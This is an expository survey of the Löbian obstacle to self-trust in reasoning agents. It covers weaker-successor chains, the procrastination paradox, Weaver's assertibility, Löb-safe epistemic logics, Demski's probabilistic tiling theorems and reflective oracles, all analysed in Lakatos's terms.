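The problem is clearest for an action b that the parent can prove to be bad. The parent needs to show that the successor won't take b, which means showing that T doesn't prove G(b). T already proves that G(b) is false, so a proof of G(b) would make T inconsistent. The parent would therefore have to prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

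A cleverer argument within T won't help either, at least if the successor considers each action separately and takes b whenever T proves G(b). Then "the successor takes b" is equivalent to □G(b), so the parent has to prove exactly the conditional in step 3.

The parent cannot simply assume the conditional either. If it adds "whatever T proves is true" to T, it gets a new theory, and the same question arises for a successor that reasons in that theory. If T proved □G(b) → G(b) for every action b, it would also prove, by Löb's theorem, that every action achieves the goal. The agent could then take any action, including ones it had proved to be bad.

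The same difficulty arises even when an agent doesn't build another agent. An agent that leaves itself unchanged overnight relies on tomorrow's agent, which will reason in the same theory and act on proofs that today's agent hasn't seen.

### Acting on news of a proof

The mathematician Nik Weaver gives simpler versions of the problem in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). A machine is allowed to perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already predict the result. The same problem can arise without an assistant, because the machine might find a short proof that A is provable when the shortest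 proof of A itself is astronomically long.

One could change the rule so that the machine may also act when it has proved that A is provable. Weaver points out that this handles the cases of the assistant and the long proof, but not some related ones. For example, the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Either possibility ought to justify the action, but the new rule doesn't let the machine act.

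Another case involves infinitely many sentences. Let A(n) be "the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that, for every n, A(n) is provable. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a mechanical check will show this. If n does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But the theory can't then prove that, for every n, A(n) is true, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

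The parent agent has a similar problem. It doesn't know which action its successor will take, so there is no single sentence for the successor to report as proved. It knows only that, for each possible action, the successor would need a proof before taking it.

### Weaker successors

The simplest way to avoid this obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own soundness, but a theory can prove that a weaker one is sound.

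Let T₀ be the original theory, and assume it is sound. Form T₁ by adding, for each sentence P in the language of T₀, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". These axioms are true, so T₁ is sound too. A parent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, because the conditional it needs in step 3 is now one of its axioms. T₂ adds the corresponding axioms for T₁, T₃ adds those for T₂, and so on.

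The drawback is that every successor is weaker than its parent. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ does not prove its own consistency. For example, suppose a machine searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀ and will cause an explosion if it finds one. An agent that reasons in T₁ can prove that the machine is harmless, but its successor, which reasons in T₀, can't.

This loss hardly matters for one or two generations, since few practical decisions depend on whether arithmetic is consistent. The more serious problem is that the chain ends. If the first agent reasons in T₁₀₀, its hundredth descendant reasons in T₀ and has no weaker theory on the list to give a successor. Starting higher only postpones this. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) identifies the Löbian obstacle with this loss of strength: if each agent must prove that building the next one achieves the goal, their theories must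 become successively weaker. Even an agent that only wants to carry on as it is would have to weaken itself.

### The obstacle in Lakatos's terms

The naive conjecture is that a sound reasoner can approve an equally capable copy of itself. The argument is that the copy acts only on what it has proved, and what it proves is true because its theory is sound, so its actions achieve the goal. The hidden lemma is that a theory can assert its own soundness. We can see from outside the theory that it is sound, but the reasoner has to prove this from inside. Cauchy's argument about continuous functions contains a similar slip, since it also treats two different statements as the same. An agent that reasons in Peano Arithmetic is a local counterexample because its theory violates the lemma, and a global one because it can't approve its copy.

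The history fits Lakatos's pattern less well. In his examples, mathematicians believe a proof until someone finds a counterexample. Here the counterexample came first, and anyone trained in logic would have recognised the false lemma at once. Weaver calls a theory's inability to affirm its own soundness "an unhappy but familiar phenomenon". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's new contribution was to show what this inability means for an agent that has to act.

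Restricting approval to weaker successors is an instance of lemma-incorporation. The revised theorem is that a reasoner can approve a successor if it can prove the successor's theory sound. This does well on two of the three questions for judging a revision, because the condition comes from a particular step of the argument and explains why the copy fails. But the revision loses much of the conjecture's content, because it no longer covers the equally capable copy that the conjecture was about.

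It is less clear that Löb's theorem refutes the conjecture itself. To apply a theorem about theories and proofs to a conjecture about reasoners and approval, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff assumed that approving a successor means proving that it will achieve the goal. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Avoiding the obstacle does not establish the conjecture for such agents. Demski and colleagues have since sketched some positive results for them, but describe their first theorem as "not very satisfying".

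Other researchers no longer require proof. A Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that the change is an improvement. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with statistical evidence and limit the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, which they acknowledge is a weaker guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives up exact self-verification, arguing that the Löbian obstacle forbids "full certification of a structural successor". That overstates the obstacle, because a parent can certify a successor whose theory is weaker than its own.

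The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads □ as "the agent knows" instead of "the theory proves". Standard logics of knowledge satisfy all three Löb conditions. For example, an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. These logics also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If they allow self-referential sentences, it follows that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. A logician could ban such sentences, but Ahrenbach objects that people can reason about them and any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well. His argument shows that the problem affects a whole family of idealised reasoners, but not that it affects every reasoner, since people often fail to see the consequences of what they know.

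Löb's theorem is therefore best understood as a counterexample to this family of formalisations, and the informal conjecture remains open. People regularly rely on colleagues' proofs without checking every line, and this is probably not always a mistake. Some critics go further and argue that the obstacle rests on a wrong idea of trust.

A critic who says the formalisation is wrong needs to offer another account of reasoning and approval, and then prove that a reasoner of that kind can approve its equal. Saving the conjecture by declaring that an agent which acts only on proofs isn't really a reasoner would be monster-barring. For the new account to avoid the derivation, either the parent must not need to infer G(b) from □G(b), or what licenses the successor's actions must violate one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem.

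## Ways around the obstacle to self-trust

An agent that acts only on its own proofs can't approve a successor that reasons in the same theory. Since 2013, researchers have tried to overcome this obstacle by giving the successor a different theory, relaxing the rule for when an agent may act, weakening the logic of knowledge, or replacing proof with probability.

### Chains with no last agent

If every agent must give its successor a weaker theory, and the theories count down from a fixed starting point, the chain ends. In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two ways to construct a chain that doesn't end. Every agent can prove that it should activate the next one, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level chosen at the start.

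*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes a sequence of theories from that draft, T₁, T₂, T₃, … All of them contain Peano Arithmetic, and each proves that the next one is sound. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because no theory in the sequence has to prove its own soundness. The theories are consistent but not sound, so some of what they prove is false.

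### The procrastination paradox

In one thought experiment, somebody has to press a button at least once, but the day doesn't matter. A different agent is on duty each day. Each agent would rather leave the job to its successors, so it presses the button only if it fails to find a proof that a later agent will press it. The agent on day n reasons in Tₙ as follows.

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press it.
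2. Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so if tomorrow's agent finds such a proof, a later agent really will press the button.
3. Either way, somebody presses the button after day n.

The agent therefore does nothing. But every other agent can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and every theory in the chain proves a false statement.

The falsehood never leads to a contradiction. For any particular day, Tₙ can prove that the agent on duty doesn't press the button, but it also proves that someone presses it on some day. Refuting the second claim would require checking every day, and a proof can cover only finitely many. A consistent theory can therefore still mislead an agent that relies on it.

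Nobody can put things off for ever, and the paradox goes away if there is a last day. The last agent has no successor, so it presses the button, and every earlier agent was right to wait. Making a late press worth less than an early one may also help. But the endless version still matters. A person sees at once that waiting in it is a mistake, while these agents can prove that it isn't, so the 2013 chain hasn't captured whatever people do when they trust their future selves.

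The paradox is a counterexample to a permissive principle of self-trust, which says that an agent may rely on its successor whenever it can prove the successor's theory sound. The hidden lemma is that the agent's own theory is sound, since a proof of soundness gives little reason to trust the successor if it comes from a theory that also proves falsehoods. The lemma fails for any endless chain of theories that follows one known pattern and in which each theory proves the next one sound, because the agents in the chain could reason about the button as above.

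Fallenstein and Paul Christiano worked out a repair at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, which Fallenstein's note describes. Fallenstein constructs an endless chain of sound theories in which each proves only that the next one is consistent. This is weaker than proving the next one sound, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose the successor's theory is consistent, contains Peano Arithmetic, and proves that a certain machine will never explode. If the machine did explode at some step, Peano Arithmetic could prove this by running through the steps, and the successor's theory would be inconsistent. So the machine won't explode, and an agent in this chain can trust its successor to avoid such a disaster. But the agent can't trust its successor to get something done, such as making sure that somebody eventually presses a button, because no finite check could show that nobody ever does.

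### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver leaves the agent's theory alone in strength and changes the rule for acting. He adds to it a notion of *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, meaning a fully convincing argument of any kind and not only a formal proof in one particular theory. Write ■A for "A is assertible". The most important axioms are these:

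- If A, then ■A. Weaver calls this *capture*.
- If ■(A → B) and ■A, then ■B.
- If every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is assertible, then so is "A(n) holds for every n".
- Every basic axiom of the system is assertible.

Weaver has to leave out the converse of capture, "if ■A, then A", because the system can express a sentence L that means "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture it is assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. With the converse of capture, L's falsity would imply that L is not assertible, which is L itself, so the system would be inconsistent. For a similar reason, Weaver doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

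The main theorem is that the system can prove the single statement "every theorem of this system is assertible". The proof works line by line. The axioms are assertible, by stipulation or by capture, and the rule of inference leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences, so the last line of any proof is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't block this result, because the system never infers "true" from "assertible".

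Weaver then proposes that whenever a sentence A would permit an action, ■A should permit it too. This settles the cases where a machine knows a proof exists but can't act on it. If the machine's assistant reports a proof of A, A is assertible, and the machine may act without checking the proof. If the machine has shown only that A is true or provable, A is assertible in either case. And if it has shown that every instance A(n) is provable, "A(n) holds for every n" is assertible, even though the machine may not be able to prove it.

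Weaver proves that this doesn't make permission too easy to obtain if the original theory of arithmetic is sound: the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that the statement is assertible, and so on. Consistency alone isn't enough. If the original theory is Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", the system proves ■(0 = 1), and the machine may do anything. Somebody still has to judge that the theory is sound, and in Weaver's proposal this is the designer, who is outside the system.

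Delegating action is harder than delegating proof, because a parent agent has to endorse in advance every judgement its successor might act on. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by letting the successor think but not act or, for a machine that rewrites itself, by limiting which parts of its code it may change.

He also constructs agents that do act. Each agent needs a proof that its action makes the goal assertible at some depth, where depth 2 means "it is assertible that the goal is assertible". Let κ₁ be the first agent's depth and κ₂ the second's.

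1. The first agent can prove that the second, once activated, will do something, and that it will have proved that this makes the goal assertible at depth κ₂.
2. By the main theorem, whatever the second agent has proved is assertible. This adds one level.
3. So activating the second agent makes the goal assertible at depth κ₂ + 1. If κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, that is exactly what the first agent's rule requires.

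If the depths were ordinary whole numbers, the chain would end after κ₁ steps. Weaver instead introduces κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on as names without assigned values, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of these axioms, but the system is consistent because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any finite number. Weaver calls this solution "nonstandard", says the same of the two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

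The construction also seems open to procrastination, because the three steps don't require any agent to do the job itself. The first agent needs to know that the second will do *something*, and activating a third agent counts.

### Knowledge without introspection

The standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for agents that can think about self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach proposes replacing them with two logics that he calls "Löb-safe". Both drop the principle that an agent which knows something also knows that it knows it. Löb's proof needs this principle, so it doesn't work in either logic. The agent's knowledge is still always true, and the agent still knows every theorem of the logic.

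Ahrenbach replaces the lost principle with a limit on what an agent may believe. In the stronger logic, an agent believes a sentence only if it doesn't also believe that it fails to know that sentence. In the weaker logic, an agent believes a sentence only if it doesn't *know* that it fails to know that sentence. He rejects a stricter rule, on which agents believe that all their beliefs amount to knowledge, because it would bring back Löb's theorem. He also thinks a realistic agent should be more modest.

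Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem can't be derived in either logic. But an agent can face problems even without Löb's theorem. One example involves the sentence D, defined as "the agent does not know D".

1. Suppose the agent knows D. What it knows is true, so D is true. But D says that the agent doesn't know it. So the agent doesn't know D.
2. That is what D says, so D is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove D in the logic, and the agent knows every theorem of the logic. So the agent knows D, which contradicts step 1.

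This is a version of the knower paradox. It uses only the two principles that Ahrenbach keeps and a sentence of the form that he says any human-like agent must be able to consider. His logics are consistent as long as the language contains no such sentence, but he criticises the standard logics because they need that restriction.

Dropping introspection therefore blocks one derivation of the contradiction but not a shorter one. Ahrenbach also proves nothing about agents that build successors, so it is unclear what his agents could approve even if the logics avoided the contradiction.

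### Expected utility instead of proof

The remaining approach gives up the demand for proof. Armstrong observed that probabilistic reasoners escape the obstacle, but this did not show that any of them trusts itself. Demski and colleagues try to show that some do, in theorems they describe as mathematical sketches. Their agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other.

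In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski says he has lost interest in the older approach because probabilistic results can be strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thinks proving something about the system as a whole is a better aim than proving a safety property of every action. At the time, he knew of nobody else still working on tiling.

**Policies.** A *policy* is a table that lists what the agent does in response to each possible observation. Some of these actions may be self-modifying. For example, an agent that makes one choice in the morning and one in the evening might rewire itself in the morning so that it will turn left in the evening. The *effective policy* replaces the rewiring with a pretence that looks the same from outside, and lists "turn left" as the evening action. If the table still contains a self-modifying action, the procedure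 is repeated. Demski and colleagues assume that this always ends in one definite table with no self-modification. To an outside observer, an agent with that table behaves just like the agent that rewires itself.

**Updateless decision theory.** The agents in these theorems follow a theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, and under most decision theories it should refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to modify itself before the toss so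 that it will pay. An updateless agent has no such reason, because it would pay anyway.

Dai's theory has two versions. In UDT 1.1, an agent compares whole policies and picks the best. In UDT 1.0, it picks the best action for one observation at a time, without knowing for certain what it does in response to the others, so it can end up with a worse policy. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of having done so, learns that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it probably chooses red on the other turn, it will choose red on this one too.

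**Choosing a whole policy.** Write V(π) for the expected utility of a policy π and eff(π) for its effective policy. Under the first assumption, *Policy Fairness*, V(π₁) = V(π₂) whenever eff(π₁) = eff(π₂). This means that an agent's rewards depend on how it behaves, not on how it came to behave that way. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise penalize agents for not modifying themselves.

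The first theorem is that, given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. For any self-modifying policy π, the effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Policy Fairness then gives V(π) = V(eff(π)), which means the agent can do just as well without modifying itself.

The two policies are exactly tied, so the agent might pick either, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it won't modify itself. Demski and colleagues are more bothered that UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in one calculation, so no earlier agent has to trust a later one whose choices it can't foresee.

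**Choosing one action at a time.** UDT 1.0 is better in this respect, but it needs an assumption that rules out cases like the two buttons. There, if the agent could rewire itself on the first turn to press green on the second, it would. Write π* for the policy the agent actually follows, V(π) for the expected utility of policy π, and V(o, a) for the expected utility of taking action a on observation o. *Policy Coordination* is the assumption that if V(π) ≥ V(π*), then V(o, π(o)) ≥ V(o, π*(o)) for every observation o. In other words, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then the agent rates each action that policy prescribes at least as highly as the action its own policy prescribes. The two buttons violate this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but the agent rates each single green press below red.

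The second theorem is that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination. Suppose it did on some observation o. Then π*(o) is self-modifying, and the agent rates it above every action that is not self-modifying. By Policy Fairness, eff(π*) is as good as π* overall. By Policy Coordination, the agent rates eff(π*)(o) at least as highly as π*(o). But eff(π*)(o) is not self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition.

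Demski and colleagues write that the coordination assumption in this result "plays too large a role" and that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

**Reasoning about its own rule.** Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion from assumptions under which the agent reasons about its own decision rule. It covers only self-modifying actions that change one entry in the table and cause no further changes. Suppose such an action forces the agent to do b later.

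1. By a more detailed fairness assumption, the action is worth exactly as much as pretending to take it, given that the agent was going to do b anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of choices, one now (without self-modification) and one later.
3. *Faith in Joint Argmax* says that the best pair is worth no more than the best choice now, given that the later choice will be whatever belongs to the best pair.
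4. The agent is certain that the later choice from the best pair is also the one that looks best when considered alone. This assumption is called Action Coordination.
5. The agent is certain that it will in fact make the choice that looks best when considered alone, because it knows that it follows UDT 1.0. The condition in step 3 therefore tells it nothing new, and can go.

So the self-modifying action is worth no more than the best choice that leaves the agent unchanged. The agent reaches this conclusion without predicting what it will do later, knowing only that it will follow its rule.

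Faith in Joint Argmax is the weak point. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) Suppose the agent's estimates are 6 if it later goes left and 5 if it later goes right, but it hasn't worked out which estimate is higher and thinks each is equally likely to be. If it now learns only that it will choose the option with the higher estimate, it will expect about 5.5, but the assumption requires it to expect at least 6. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because it requires the agent's estimate to be as good as if it knew its later choice. Action Coordination still excludes the two buttons by assumption.

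The limit on self-modification is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect to loosen it, though not completely, because an agent that learns from experience will never have seen all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The theorems also assume that self-modification always works exactly as planned. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, allows for some chance that any action will disrupt the agent's computation. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes this change as an incremental improvement.

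### Which of these are repairs

The proposals fare quite differently on the three questions for judging a revision.

| Proposal | Did the proof locate the change? | Does it explain the failure? | Did the content grow? | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless chain of 2013 | Yes | Only in part, since the theories are unsound | Yes, but with false theorems | Incorporation, later refuted |
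| Fallenstein's sound chain | Yes | Yes | Partly: the chain is endless, but covers fewer goals | Incorporation |
| Weaver, for assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Incorporation |
| Weaver, for successors that act | Yes | In part | Yes, with nonstandard depths | Incorporation, with a doubtful condition |
| Ahrenbach's logics | It located a step, but not the guilty one | No | No | Barring |
| Demski and colleagues | No | Not directly | Yes, for a different kind of agent | Change of problem |

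Ahrenbach's case is the least obvious. His solution would need barring to work, although it looks like lemma-incorporation because he studied Löb's proof and removed one of its conditions. The contradiction comes back even without that condition, and to keep it out he would have to exclude self-referential sentences, a move he rejects when others make it.

Weaver's work is the clearest success. He identified the inference that fails, from "provable" to "true", and replaced it with one that the agent can make. This change resolved several puzzles, and a separate theorem shows that the new inference doesn't let the agent derive false statements of arithmetic. However, the solution works for an assistant that only proves things, and the original question was about successors that act.

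Demski and colleagues changed the question. Lakatos's history of Euler's formula includes a similar change, to asking what V − E + F equals in general. That change was a very good one because the answer covered the old cases along with the new. The probabilistic theorems don't yet do this, since they don't establish when an agent that acts only on proofs can trust its equal. The argument for the change is that such an agent was never a good model of a reasoner. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what to study, and none of the three theorems supports it.

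### Assumptions that restate the conclusion

Anyone can prove that an agent trusts itself by assuming enough. It is useful to check whether we could tell if the assumption holds without already knowing whether the agent trusts itself.

Policy Fairness passes this check, because we can tell whether it holds by asking whether anything in the agent's situation rewards or punishes rewiring as such. A mind-reader who paid only for genuine rewiring would violate the assumption, but a bystander who paid agents to pick up a soldering iron would not, because he would also pay an agent that only pretended to rewire. Even so, the first theorem is little more than a restatement of Policy Fairness, as its short proof suggests.

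Policy Coordination does much worse. Confirming it would require checking that the agent undervalues no part of any policy at least as good as its own. One of those policies is the agent's own effective policy, so the check would already show that the agent sees no advantage in modifying itself. Baltzer's definition of a polyhedron had the same fault. The proof also uses almost nothing about how the agent decides, only that it takes the action it rates highest, so it can't explain why deciding that way should make an agent trustworthy.

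Faith in Joint Argmax falls somewhere between the two. It concerns the relation between an agent's estimates and a calculation that the agent hasn't finished, and one could study that for a particular method of forming estimates without mentioning self-modification. It also resembles the earlier obstacle. The agent that acted on proofs needed "if my theory proves that an action is good, then it is good", and this agent needs something like "if my calculation picks an action, the action is as good as the best one". Löb's theorem doesn't rule out the second statement, but an agent with limited time to think has no obvious justification for assuming it. The difficulty now concerns what an agent may expect of its own calculations rather than what it can prove about its theory, and Demski and colleagues say that a realistic theorem will have to deal with this form of it.

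## Reflective oracles and the diagonal argument

An agent can trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. But dealing with a rival or a partner often requires prediction, and two agents that try to predict each other have difficulty even with unlimited computing power.

### The regress

Suppose programs A and B each output 0 or 1. A is designed to match B's output, B is designed to differ from A's, and each has the other's source code. The obvious way for each to predict the other is to run its code. If both do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so neither program ever outputs anything.

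In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out that the problem is not just a matter of running time. If both programs are deterministic, each outputs one number. The numbers either match or differ, so one program fails, though it could have succeeded by predicting the other correctly. They quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

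A could try to break the loop by asking an oracle about B instead of running B, but an oracle for the stopping question doesn't cover programs that consult it. A stronger oracle would predict the output of every program, including programs that consult that same oracle. A diagonal argument shows that no such oracle exists. Let D be a program that asks the oracle what D will output and then outputs the opposite. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own source code.) If the oracle predicts 1, D outputs 0, and if it predicts 0, D outputs 1, so either prediction is wrong.

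The usual response is to let each oracle answer questions only about programs that have a weaker oracle or none. Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent, avoids the problem in this way. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. In Lakatos's terms this is exception-barring, which is safe but leaves out the case of two equals, as the chain of ever weaker successors did. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this omission "a pretty fundamental flaw", because the real world contains equally powerful systems.

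Letting the programs flip coins doesn't help if the oracle reports exact probabilities. A program could ask for the probability that it will output 1, then output 0 if the answer is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. An answer of ½ or more would make the true probability 0, and a lower answer would make it 1, so every answer would be wrong.

### The definition

A reflective oracle avoids this by flipping coins itself and by never reporting a probability directly. Each question to the oracle consists of a program M and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether M's probability of outputting 1 is above or below p. The answer 1 means "above" and the answer 0 means "below". Fallenstein and colleagues first define the oracle for programs that are certain to stop and output 0 or 1:

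- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

M may call the same oracle, and "probability" refers to M's behavior when run with that oracle. An oracle is *reflective* if it satisfies these conditions for every such M and every p. Repeated calls are independent, even when the query is the same. Otherwise, one program could predict another's behavior by making the same query.

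Now let D query the oracle about whether D's own probability of outputting 1 is above or below ½. D outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1, and 1 if it answers 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then D outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

1. Suppose 1 − x is greater than ½. Then the oracle must always answer 1, so x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − x is less than ½. Then the oracle must always answer 0, so x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, which is also a contradiction.
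3. So 1 − x = ½, and x = ½. The definition permits this, because D's probability is exactly at the threshold.

The definition allows any odds at the threshold, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this question about D as if by tossing a fair coin. The oracle is still informative about D, because it always answers "above" for a threshold of 0.49 and "below" for 0.51.

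Some programs require other values of x. Suppose a program asks the same question about itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. It outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)², which must again equal ½, so x is about 0.29. A program that outputs the oracle's answer outputs 1 with probability x, and the conditions hold whether x is 0, ½ or 1. Löb's theorem settled the similar case of Henkin's sentence "I am provable", but the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which of the three values x takes, so there are many reflective oracles.

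### Why such an oracle exists

Choosing odds for one program is easy, but a reflective oracle needs odds for every question at once. Changing the odds for one question can change how the programs in other questions behave. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable odds exist. A fixed point of a rule is an input that the rule returns unchanged.

For D alone, the rule takes a guess x at the probability that the oracle answers 1, and returns the probability that a truthful oracle would have given how D behaves under that guess. If x is below ½, D outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rule returns 1. If x is above ½, the rule returns 0. A reflective oracle needs an x that the rule returns unchanged.

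If the oracle can only answer 0 or 1 with certainty, the rule has no fixed point, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Allowing intermediate odds is not enough by itself, because the rule's output jumps from 1 to 0 as x passes ½. But if the oracle may answer with any odds when D's probability is exactly ½, the rule permits every value from 0 to 1 at x = ½, including ½ itself, which is the fixed point.

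To handle infinitely many questions, the full proof uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension of a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani. A candidate consists of odds for every question and a guess at every program's probability of outputting 1. The rule updates each guess by looking one step ahead. If a program is about to flip a fair coin, its new guess is the average of the guesses for the two states it might reach. If it is about to consult the oracle, the new guess is an average weighted by the oracle's odds. The rule also updates the odds to make them consistent with the guesses. At a fixed point, the guesses are correct for every program that is certain to stop with output 0 or 1, and the odds satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle.

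Random answers help meet two main requirements of Fan's theorem. The set of candidates must be *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. The probabilities from 0 to 1 form a convex set, but the two answers 0 and 1 alone don't. The rule must also have a *closed graph*, roughly meaning that if a sequence of candidates and permitted updates converges, the limit of the updates is permitted for the limit of the candidates.

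This second requirement explains the exemption at the threshold. If M's probability falls towards p along a sequence of candidates, the truthful answer is 1 throughout, so the limit of the answers is 1. If M's probability rises towards p instead, the limit is 0. In both cases M's probability in the limit is exactly p, so the rule must permit both answers there. The theorem also requires the permitted updates to form a convex set, so the rule must permit answering 1 with any probability between 0 and 1, as the definition does.

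### Approximating the oracle

The existence proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues later proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's odds, though it doesn't indicate when they are close.

1. List all possible questions in some fixed order.
2. At stage k, assign odds to the first k questions, using only multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
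3. Run the programs in these questions for k steps, allowing for rounding errors in the odds. Reject the assignment if it already gives a wrong answer about one of them.
4. If the assignment survives, look for a slightly refined version that also covers the next question. If every refinement fails, go back and try another assignment.

Each stage has only finitely many possible assignments, so the search can return to it only finitely often. It eventually settles on one assignment at each stage, and these assignments converge to a reflective oracle. But nobody can tell when a stage has settled, because an error may show up only after some program has run for a very long time. The proof that the search never runs out of assignments uses the fixed-point theorem, although the search itself does not.

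The result was unexpected. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues including Leike and Taylor, reports that the original construction had seemed to involve a continuous hierarchy of oracles. The resulting probabilities seemed like they might lie outside the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard ranking of problems that no program can solve. Limit-computable problems are near the bottom of that ranking.

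Leike and colleagues also expected readers to be surprised that a reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, since it makes definite statements about what programs output. If it could, a program could work out when the guesses about the limit-computable oracle had settled, and so calculate that oracle's odds on any question to within ⅓. The program could do this for a question about itself and then output the opposite of the likelier answer. Because the program involves no chance, the oracle would have to answer this question with certainty, so a margin of ⅓ is enough to tell which answer it gives. The program would therefore make the answer false. The oracle avoids this contradiction because some of its answers are random, which prevents programs from getting enough information to calculate its odds this closely.

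A similar argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable. *Resource limited reflective oracles* describes a variant that an ordinary program can compute, but this variant answers accurately only about programs that run for a short time.

### How the definition changed

The first published version concerned sentences of set theory instead of programs. In a comment on it, Christiano said that he and Jessica Taylor had worked out a similar idea with oracle machines in April 2013, after he discussed it with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He thought more people would understand it in that form. Fallenstein then switched to oracle machines to make the idea clearer, not because a proof had failed.

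Taylor's *Forum Digest* (2015) traces the next few versions. At first the oracle answered 0 to any question about a program that might fail to stop with some oracle. This made it awkward to define a version of Solomonoff's predictor, which in effect runs a randomly chosen program, because some programs run for ever. Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015) explains that the predictor can't use the oracle to identify and skip these programs, because a program could query the oracle about whether it will run for ever, and then run for ever only if the answer is no.

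Fallenstein's solution was to treat every program as if it always produced output. If a program has some chance of running for ever, the oracle assigns that probability to possible outputs, arbitrarily but consistently. This version also allowed questions about long strings of output. Fallenstein soon dropped that feature after finding, while working on a reflective version of AIXI, that it was enough to ask for the next symbol given the earlier ones. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains the change.

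Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle in Fallenstein and colleagues' 2015 existence proof has a single cutoff somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. It answers "above" for thresholds below the cutoff and "below" for thresholds above it. Leike and colleagues require definite answers only for thresholds below 0.3 or above 0.5, and let the oracle randomise in any way in between. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this slightly simplified the proof of limit-computability. The condition that Fallenstein and colleagues state for programs that may not stop is already this loose, and the single cutoff appears only in their proof, although Wyeth and colleagues describe the looser requirement as a departure from the 2015 definition.

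A drawback of the looser definition is that there may be no single cutoff to locate by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Without one, the same search can end at a different point each time, so Leike and colleagues have to use the average result.

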